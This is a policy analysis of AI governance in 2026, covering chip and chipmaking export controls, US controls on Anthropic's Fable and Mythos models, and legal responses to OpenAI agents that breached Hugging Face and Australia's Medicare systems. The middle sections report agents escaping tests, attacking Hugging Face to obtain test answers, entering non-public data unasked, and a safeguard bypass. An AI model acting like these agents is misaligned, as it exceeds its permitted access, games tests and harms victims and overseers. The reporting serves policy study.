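An authority that licenses training runs needs to know who can carry one out. The best clue is hardware, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors that only a few companies can make. Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and American controls on chips both take advantage of this small number of suppliers. In June 2026 the American government also applied export controls to two finished models. These controls are mainly meant to keep technology from China and other rivals, and they do little to change how developers elsewhere handle risk.

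### Why governments can control hardware

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, but making an advanced chip requires a factory, and the most advanced factories need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only company that makes these machines, according to *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and its owner depends on ASML's engineers and spare parts for years after the sale.

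Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors draws more than 100 megawatts, so at least the grid operator will know about it.

Control gets harder further along the supply chain. ASML sells a few hundred lithography machines a year, while Nvidia's suppliers make millions of processors, each small enough to fit in a suitcase. Computing power is even harder to control, because customers can rent it from another continent without moving any hardware across a border.

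### The Dutch export licence

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export its most advanced machines outside the EU. The minister for foreign trade is responsible for the decision, and the government judges each application separately. EUV machines need a licence because they can serve both civil and military purposes. They fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, as EFE's *El tira y afloja entre China y Trump arrastra a ASML* explains. In this arrangement, 42 countries agree on which goods of this kind to control.

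The Netherlands has never let an EUV machine go to China. In 2019 it blocked the first sale at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

Chinese chipmakers then turned to machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and prints coarser patterns. Adding these machines to the Wassenaar list would have required the consent of every member, including Russia. The Netherlands therefore used a provision of EU law that lets a member state require licences for additional goods on grounds of public security. Since September 2023 it has required licences to export ASML's NXT:2000i and newer DUV machines. Mint's *US-China tech war* reports that in January 2024 ASML's executives said they expected no licences to ship these machines to China that year, and that the restrictions would reduce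 the company's equipment sales there by 10 to 15 per cent.

The Netherlands added two older DUV models to its export controls in September 2024, taking over a control that the United States had previously exercised. In April 2025 it added some of the equipment that chipmakers use to measure and inspect their products. In 2026 the main dispute was about the maintenance of machines already in China, which the Dutch rules still allow.

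The Dutch licence has fairly traditional security aims. When the cabinet announced the DUV controls in 2023, it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid unwanted strategic dependencies and preserve the Dutch lead in technology. Preventing loss of control over AI was not one of its aims, and a buyer does not have to show that the AI developers who will use its chips test their models. The licence may still reduce some AI risks as a side effect, by limiting how many companies can train a frontier model.

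### What the controls have done to Chinese chip production

The controls have made advanced chips more expensive for China, but have not stopped it from making them. A DUV machine cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so Chinese engineers split a pattern over several exposures and align them very precisely. Each exposure is another chance to spoil the chip. Suppose that one exposure in a hundred does so. With ten critical layers and one exposure per layer, 90 per cent of the chips survive. With four exposures per layer, the share falls to 67 per cent:

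0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

These numbers are only an illustration, but according to IO+, the real process also costs more and yields fewer working chips. The process is still good enough for Huawei to produce its Ascend processors, on which much of China's AI development depends. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses ASML's NXT:2000i-class machines for its 7-nanometre chips, and that China has no machine of its own that can replace them in mass production.

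The Dutch controls also left China time to stock up on DUV machines. Chinese manufacturers bought more than 13 billion dollars' worth between 2024 and early 2026, though some were probably simpler ones that need no licence. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It is much harder to say how far behind China would be without any controls, because Chinese companies would also have bought more foreign chips and had less reason to develop their own.

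### The dispute over the MATCH Act

American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* American lawmakers from both parties want to close this gap. The MATCH Act, a bill from April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt the American restrictions. These include a ban on selling immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, anywhere in China, and a presumption against licensing sales, spare parts or technical support to five Chinese companies.

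If the allies refused, the United States could apply its own rules to any foreign machine that contains American technology. ASML could hardly avoid these rules, because the light source in its EUV machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego.

Withholding maintenance is probably the strongest measure left. Without maintenance, the output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+, whereas a ban on new sales would have little effect on companies that have already stocked up. But withholding maintenance might work only once. Critics of the bill expect Chinese engineers to take the machines apart, modify them and learn to copy them.

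The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November and called its reach beyond American borders "unacceptable". It prefers to decide case by case and to cooperate voluntarily. China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue of 32.7 billion euros, or about 10.8 billion. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That would be more than 4.5 billion euros, several times the service revenue that critics usually cite, so the estimate presumably includes lost machine sales to Chinese customers.

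The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported the Dutch position on 30 November, saying that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on each other. Members of Congress were then negotiating whether to add the restrictions to the annual defence bill, which they could pass in December, according to finanzen.at's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

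The Dutch objection about who decides is fair, but it would be more convincing if the cabinet also said whether it thinks ASML should keep servicing machines that make processors for Huawei.

### American controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By 2025, companies needed a licence to ship these chips to China, to most of the Middle East, or to any company in the world with a Chinese parent, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

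In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend chip export controls to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule put 19 destinations in a trusted group, effectively barred exports to 25 others, and capped exports to the rest. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, the rule would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

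US policy towards China has since both loosened and tightened. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, in return for the US government receiving a quarter of the proceeds. Reports in July 2026 described H200 exports to China as "minimal", so the permission had not yet given Chinese developers much computing power. But selling exceptions to its own controls makes it harder for the US to persuade the Dutch government that every ASML machine in China is a threat.

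On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips abroad. They had been renting them in data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same applies if the company given access is from one of about twenty other states under American arms embargoes. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 750 H100s.

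That limit is low. If training uses 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, 750 of them deliver:

750 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that rate a company would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the American laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several providers, because the rule adds up capacity only within one data centre or across linked ones. It could fine-tune and run many models that way, but training a frontier model on scattered computers remains difficult.

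The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies are exempt if they report what they do. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit get 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which is a weak spot because a data centre can use the same chips to train a language model.

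The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive in court. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power is not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

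### Registers, customer checks and chip location

A register of the owners and locations of large clusters would tell governments more about who has computing power. In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, which would give the government much of the information that a register would contain.

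In a customer check, a cloud provider finds out, as a bank would, who is renting computing power, who owns that company and, ideally, what it wants the computing power for. In practice, the November rule requires many foreign data centres to make such checks. A chip supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the checks are meant to find Chinese owners, so an American or European company that planned a reckless training run would pass.

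The third measure is to verify where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key from the chip, and a chip that never replies may have been smuggled or may just be switched off. American lawmakers proposed compulsory location checks in the Chip Security Act of 2025. The same technique could help states verify a treaty, which is why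 Dassen wants the Netherlands to study it with ASML.

| Measure | Where | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to export EUV and advanced DUV machines | Netherlands | Law |
| End to servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories | United States, for its allies | Bill before Congress |
| Licence to export advanced AI chips to China | United States | Law |
| Licence and customer checks for large-scale remote access | United States, for data centres worldwide | Rule issued, due to take effect on 19 November |
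| Reporting of large clusters | United States | Ordered in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Disclosure of chip imports and power use | Malaysia | Announced |
| Verification of chip location | United States and Netherlands | Proposed by individual lawmakers |

The register is the most useful of the three for safety. It would cover every large developer, whatever its nationality, and a licensing authority could compare it with the training runs that companies report. The Netherlands could start one for its own territory at little cost, but it would have few entries unless other EU countries joined.

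### How Fable and Mythos went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June 2026. Its safeguards pass questions about hacking and biology to another model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those safeguards, and Anthropic intended it for selected organisations in a programme to find flaws in important software. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos through this programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

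On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

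The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and repair its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt every new release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence that would let anyone check Anthropic's account.

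After two weeks of talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day. In return, the company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious use, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. It also agreed to give the government access to models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement (Cyber Security News, 2026).

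The order was therefore also a way to obtain safety commitments that no American law required. It was poorly targeted as protection against misuse, because an American criminal who could bypass the safeguards was as dangerous as a foreign one. Only Anthropic's decision to disable the models for everyone kept both from using them.

### Who lost access, and what the Dutch cabinet concluded

The D66 MPs Oualhadj and El Boujdaini assumed in their written questions (*Vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini*, 2026) that Anthropic had disabled the models for people who were not American citizens. Aerdts answered on 31 August that all users had lost access, and Anthropic's statement supports her. The order targeted the group the MPs described, but Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone.

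In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, the cabinet's reply of 30 June, Aerdts (2026) wrote that the ban had not significantly distorted competition, since American users had lost access too. That was true for the first two weeks, but the order itself distinguished by nationality, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were American. If Anthropic finds a reliable way to check its users' nationality, a similar order could cut off only foreigners.

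In August Aerdts confirmed that the cabinet had received no warning and that no European model was comparable to Fable or Mythos. She still thought the direct effect on Dutch competitiveness was small, because enough good alternatives remained, and noted that freely available models were getting close to the best ones. She also cited research showing that finding software flaws often does not require a frontier model. This research is reassuring for routine security work, but less so for longer tasks, such as the simulated network attack that only Mythos Preview could complete in April.

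The cabinet's estimate also covers the loss of one company's models. The two MPs had asked whether OpenAI's and Google's models carried the same risk, and Aerdts replied only in general terms that relying on models from outside the EU increases dependence. If the US government restricted all three companies at once, the alternatives would be Chinese, open-weight or well behind the frontier.

Aerdts left preparation for such a loss largely to the users. Under the Dutch cyber security law, in force since 15 August, operators of vital infrastructure must have a continuity plan, which must cover the loss of a frontier model if they depend on one. She does not consider it the government's job to write exit strategies for them. Each operator knows its own systems best, but a hospital cannot see whether fifty others have chosen the same American model as their fallback. The government could find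 this out by collecting the plans. It already analyses strategic dependencies, but shares the results with parliament only in confidence.

For the longer term, the cabinet wants more European capacity. It did not dispute an estimate, based on figures from mid-2025, that Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 80 per cent. France and Germany are working with the European Commission on a public-private organisation to develop frontier systems, and the Netherlands has expressed conditional interest in joining. Until a European frontier system exists, the cabinet relies on cooperation with partners to secure access to frontier models, which is one of the aims of its international strategy.

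A Dutch threat to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines if the Netherlands lost access to AI models would not be very credible. ASML depends on American parts and sells almost nothing in Europe, and if the threat were carried out, it would lose its best customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

### Smuggling, efficiency and substitutes

The most familiar objection to chip controls is smuggling, which weakens them but does not make them pointless. A smuggler can supply hundreds or thousands of chips more easily than the hundred thousand that a large cluster needs, and cannot offer the manufacturer's support. Weak enforcement may be the larger problem. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of links to China. *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026) reports that Trump defended the commerce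 secretary, Howard Lutnick, by saying that he had not wanted to damage relations with Beijing.

Efficiency gains undermine the controls more steadily, as they do compute thresholds. If efficiency triples each year, 750 chips could do in two years' time what takes 6,750 today. The controls can still preserve a military lead as everyone's models improve, because American developers benefit from the same gains and have far more chips. But the controls can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

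Both sides in the debate over the MATCH Act base arguments on the prospect of China replacing ASML's machines with its own. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says ASML should stop supplying China because Beijing will use the company's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. The bill's critics answer that a cut-off would make China develop substitutes faster. Moolenaar is probably right about Beijing's intention, since it wanted its own chip industry before the controls began. The critics have a point about timing, because a Chinese factory that can still buy a proven ASML machine has little reason to risk its production on an untested domestic one.

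The harm to allies is more certain than the benefits. China has threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with other countries' sanctions, so it could punish ASML for obeying another country's law. China could also restrict exports of raw materials that European industry needs. The Netherlands may reasonably accept such harm to keep its machines from strengthening a hostile army. It has less reason to do so for AI safety, because the models that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 came from American developers, whose access to chips is not limited by these controls.

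## Powers to act after an incident

Chip controls cannot prevent accidents in an American company's own tests. After an incident, a government may want to require a report, order the system stopped, prosecute, or secure compensation for the victims. When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, existing laws provided for little of this.

### The two intrusions

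In July about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents reached five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks.

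On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medical care gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports. It emailed a general government address, and the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

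OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. But in one respect the case is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody had asked this agent to hack anything.

### What the reporting rules would have required

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. They acknowledged that for now they could decide for themselves whether to tell anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

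Three sets of rules elsewhere give companies deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a serious cyber security breach and two if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. None of these periods starts before the company knows of the incident. Press accounts place OpenAI's discovery in August but don't give the day, so the table counts from both the first and last days of that month.

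| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline if OpenAI found out on 1 August | Deadline if it found out on 31 August | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | Doubtful |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No |

The email of 10 September would have missed the European and New York deadlines no matter which day in August OpenAI found out. It would have met California's deadline if OpenAI found out on 26 August or later.

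But none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the incident. The EU code covers models on the European market, and companies report to the AI Office. An agent reading statistics outside Europe may also not count as a serious incident under the code. Under SB 53, companies report to a Californian agency, and loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The RAISE Act defines incidents in much the same way and does not take effect until January 2027.

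A short reporting deadline would also have had a limited effect. The email came 84 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI noticed nothing for the first 44 to 74 of those days. A rule requiring notification within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by 7 to 37 days. A duty to monitor agents and review their logs promptly could have saved more time.

In August, two Dutch MPs asked Aerdts to argue in Europe for a duty to report escapes from test environments both to a supervisor and to the organisations affected, as companies must do with data leaks (El Boujdaini and Zwinkels (2026), in *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini (D66) en Zwinkels (CDA)*). They also asked about the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered during tests, and whether any of them were Dutch. Aerdts postponed her reply because the subject needed further analysis (Aerdts (2026), in *Uitstel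 beantwoording vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*). She answered on 5 October, 47 days after the MPs submitted their questions (Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels*).

Telling the victims is the most useful part of the proposal. A hospital that learns an AI agent has been in its files can fix the vulnerability the same day, while a supervisor in Brussels can do little for the hospital until it knows.

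### What Australia has proposed

Australia's parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, before the government knew of the breach, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In September the government ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which it wants to include in an AI bill in 2027.

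The bill would require companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A new regulator could impose significant penalties on a company that breaks its security duties, refuses independent checks of its models or fails to report quickly. The existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

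These duties would apply during development as well as after release, so Australia would avoid the dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers tests. It would still have to enforce the duties against companies that do their testing in California. The government hopes to attract AI training to Australia, partly to gain more influence over the developers. But it would then have the same reason to be lenient as other host countries.

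The Australian government has not yet said how quickly companies would have to report an incident. Australian firms must already disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), so a similar deadline seems likely. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that reports must also be complete and go to the right place, and that OpenAI's had met neither requirement.

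In Australia, companies that report incidents on time may get some protection from penalties, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics. There is a good argument for this, based on what happened to OpenAI in California. It admitted more than 80 escapes to the state's investigators, after publicly disclosing only 27, and the larger number then appeared in the state's complaint against it. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to count fewer incidents. Protection makes sense when a company reports a new kind of failure, but much less when it keeps reporting the same one.

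### Who may order a system stopped

During both intrusions, only OpenAI could switch the agents off. Hugging Face could block them from its own systems but could not end the test they came from.

The American government is best placed to give OpenAI an order, but its proposed emergency powers over dangerous models are not yet law. Export controls like those that took Fable and Mythos offline in June would do little to stop a test that American staff run in an American data centre.

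California is seeking a court order that could change how OpenAI tests all its future models, but the state filed its suit four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A lawsuit can address a recurring problem, but it is too slow to stop an attack that is still going on. The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but that would not stop an experiment elsewhere either.

The Dutch government has even less power. Suppose an AI agent in a foreign data centre began to attack a Dutch grid operator. The operator could disconnect the affected systems, and the authorities could help with the defence and ask the developer to intervene. If the agent ran on servers in the Netherlands, a public prosecutor could, with a judge's permission, order the hosting company to block access to data in order to end a crime. But the prosecutor can use that power only when a crime is suspected,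 which is a problem if nobody intended the attack.

Aerdts told MPs in April that people must be able to stop any high-risk AI system, according to Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris waarschuwt voor risico's van autonome AI-assistenten*. She was answering questions about OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks for its users on their own computers. She was describing a design requirement for certain products, which does not give any official the power to stop a system. The requirement would not normally cover an experimental agent inside a developer's laboratory.

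The Netherlands could do something about this without a new law by agreeing with each large developer on a contact who is available day and night and has the authority to halt a run. In return, it would give the developers a Dutch contact address. The Australian email shows that even providing such an address is not yet routine. The agreement would depend on the developer's goodwill, but in the first hours of an attack the contact's phone number would probably be more useful than a right to start proceedings.

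### A threat without an attacker

Senator Nicolaï's questions of 25 September concern a gap in the tasks of the Dutch security services. In 2024 the services expected malicious people to remain the main danger, and their legal tasks are based on a similar assumption.

Under a bill that was open for public consultation at the time, the AIVD's security task would be to investigate people and organisations whose aims or activities raise a serious suspicion of danger. Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, asks whether that is enough when the danger comes from the behaviour of an AI system and nobody intended it. If the cabinet thinks it is, the senator wants to know who or what the AIVD would investigate: the company, its directors, its engineers, or the system and the computers it runs on.

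The AIVD could probably investigate a company that repeatedly tests dangerous agents without isolating them properly, because the words "or through their activities" cover what a company does, whatever its aims. The wording is a bigger problem for the MIVD, the military service. One of its tasks under the bill is to help prevent activities that have the purpose of harming the armed forces' security or readiness. An agent that enters a military network while looking for something else has no such purpose, and neither does its developer. Adding "or effect" after "purpose" would solve most of this problem.

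Nicolaï also asks about a provision for urgent cases, which would let the services respond to an unforeseen threat without first changing the official list of subjects they investigate. The senator's example is an AI system that attacks vital Dutch infrastructure. If an urgent investigation must still fit one of the services' ordinary tasks, the provision would save time but would not let them investigate threats outside those tasks.

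In November, the NCTV warned that a disruptive cyber incident would eventually happen in the Netherlands. ANP's *NCTV waarschuwt* describes a report in which the attackers are criminals and states, who use AI to help carry out attacks as well as prepare them.

Cyber security law mainly places reporting duties on the victim. Under the EU's rules for vital sectors, a hospital or grid operator must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. If the Medicare portal had been Dutch, these rules would have had no effect until someone discovered the intrusion. They do not require a foreign developer to report what its agent has done to others.

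### Criminal law

After the Medicare breach, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." The Australian police did not open an investigation, saying they had received no formal report of a crime. That is a weak reason, since the government was itself the victim and could have made the report. A better explanation is that officials thought OpenAI had probably not broken Australian law.

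The difficulty in prosecuting such cases is proving intent. Dutch law, for example, punishes anyone who intentionally and unlawfully enters a computer system. A court cannot convict an AI agent, and OpenAI's staff did not want it to break in. Dutch courts do accept a weaker form of intent, in which a person or company knowingly takes a considerable chance that something will happen. A prosecutor would have had trouble proving that for the first escape, but it would be easier for the eightieth, because by then the company knows what its agents tend to do.

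Australia is considering a more direct solution, a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone at the company intended, and the trial would be about the company's precautions. Australia and Britain already have a similar offence for companies whose associates pay bribes.

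A company's guilt would then depend largely on what counts as reasonable. If the British minister Narayan is right that known security measures would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, a court could use those measures as the standard. It would be harder to judge a company that took every known precaution but whose model still got around them. Punishing that company would do little good, and the proposed offence would probably not cover it.

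### Who pays for the damage

Victims can also sue. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. It would also have required courts, in some cases, to presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

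The withdrawal matters most for people harmed by ordinary AI products. A patient given a wrong diagnosis, for example, may be unable to prove how the system reached it. The withdrawal would have made less difference to Hugging Face, because the provisions on evidence covered high-risk systems, which do not normally include experimental agents, and the claimant would still have had to show that the developer was at fault.

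The EU's new directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of fault. But only natural persons can claim under it, so neither Hugging Face nor a public insurer could use it. It also applies only to products that companies have put on the market, and one of the two models in the July attack was not yet for sale.

Victims are left with ordinary national law, under which they usually have to prove fault, damage and a causal link between the two. The evidence is in the developer's logs. California's attorney general complains that even his subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A Dutch company without such powers would have less chance of finding out what happened.

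Under Dutch law, the owner of an animal generally has to pay for the damage it does, even if the owner was careful. The Dutch parliament could make it easier for victims to claim damages by adopting a similar rule for autonomous agents. Victims would not have to find a mistake made by an AI lab, and the insurers in Dassen's plan would have a clearly defined liability to insure. The rule would not have cost OpenAI much in 2026, because the agents in the Medicare case did hardly any damage that a court could express in money.

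## Slowing, pausing or banning development

Damages and prosecutions come after harm has occurred, but some scientists, politicians and AI executives want governments to act earlier by limiting how fast or how far companies develop AI. There are at least four different proposals, though news reports tend to call them all a "pause". With a slower pace, companies would keep training models but wait longer between steps. A triggered pause would stop work only if a stated danger sign appeared. A fixed moratorium would stop work for a set period whatever happened. A ban on superintelligence would forbid only that kind of AI.

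| Proposal | What would stop | Who would decide | How outsiders would check | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | Use of a new model to build its successor, for weeks or months | The company, or an agency under a new law | Evaluators inside the company | The waiting period runs out |
| Triggered pause | Training or release of a model that crosses a danger threshold | The company, an agency, or several states together | Tests of the model | Safeguards catch up |
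| Fixed moratorium | Training of models above a set level | The companies together, or governments | Left open in the best-known proposal | A date |
| Ban on superintelligence | Development of AI that far surpasses people | Parliaments, and states by treaty | A new agency that monitors frontier models | Scientific consensus and public support, or nothing at all |

### A slower pace

The most detailed case for a slower pace is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, because models were helping to build their successors, and that during the intrusion at Hugging Face a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. But he wrote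 that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

In his more specific sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, but could use the new model for safety work immediately. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

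How much such a wait slows a company down depends on how much the new model would have helped. If engineers work *s* times as fast with the new model as without it, a wait of *w* days costs them:

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. With *s* = 2, the 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research by seven days. The real delay is probably shorter, because its engineers can still use older models. A 90-day wait would delay the research by 45 days at the same speed-up, and by 81 days if the new model made work ten times as fast. The rule would therefore have little effect now but a large effect if AI took over most of the research, which is when Amodei wants it to work.

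Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits overlap with the "extra year or two" that Amodei believes would greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own standard, then, Anthropic's voluntary step is little more than a demonstration, and a long enough delay depends almost entirely on the law.

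Other executives endorsed the September essay, though they did not necessarily support the same idea. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would delay customers' access but do nothing about models inside the companies, where the summer's incidents began.

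### A pause at a danger sign

Anthropic promised a triggered pause in 2023, when it set limits for itself and pledged to halt work that might be dangerous. It loosened the pledge early in 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Few companies have such a lead in a close race, so the exception covers most situations where the pledge would matter.

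In June Anthropic proposed that governments and developers decide together when to slow down or stop AI development. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this as a simultaneous pause by well-funded laboratories in several countries, with effective verification. It infers that both the United States and China would have to take part.

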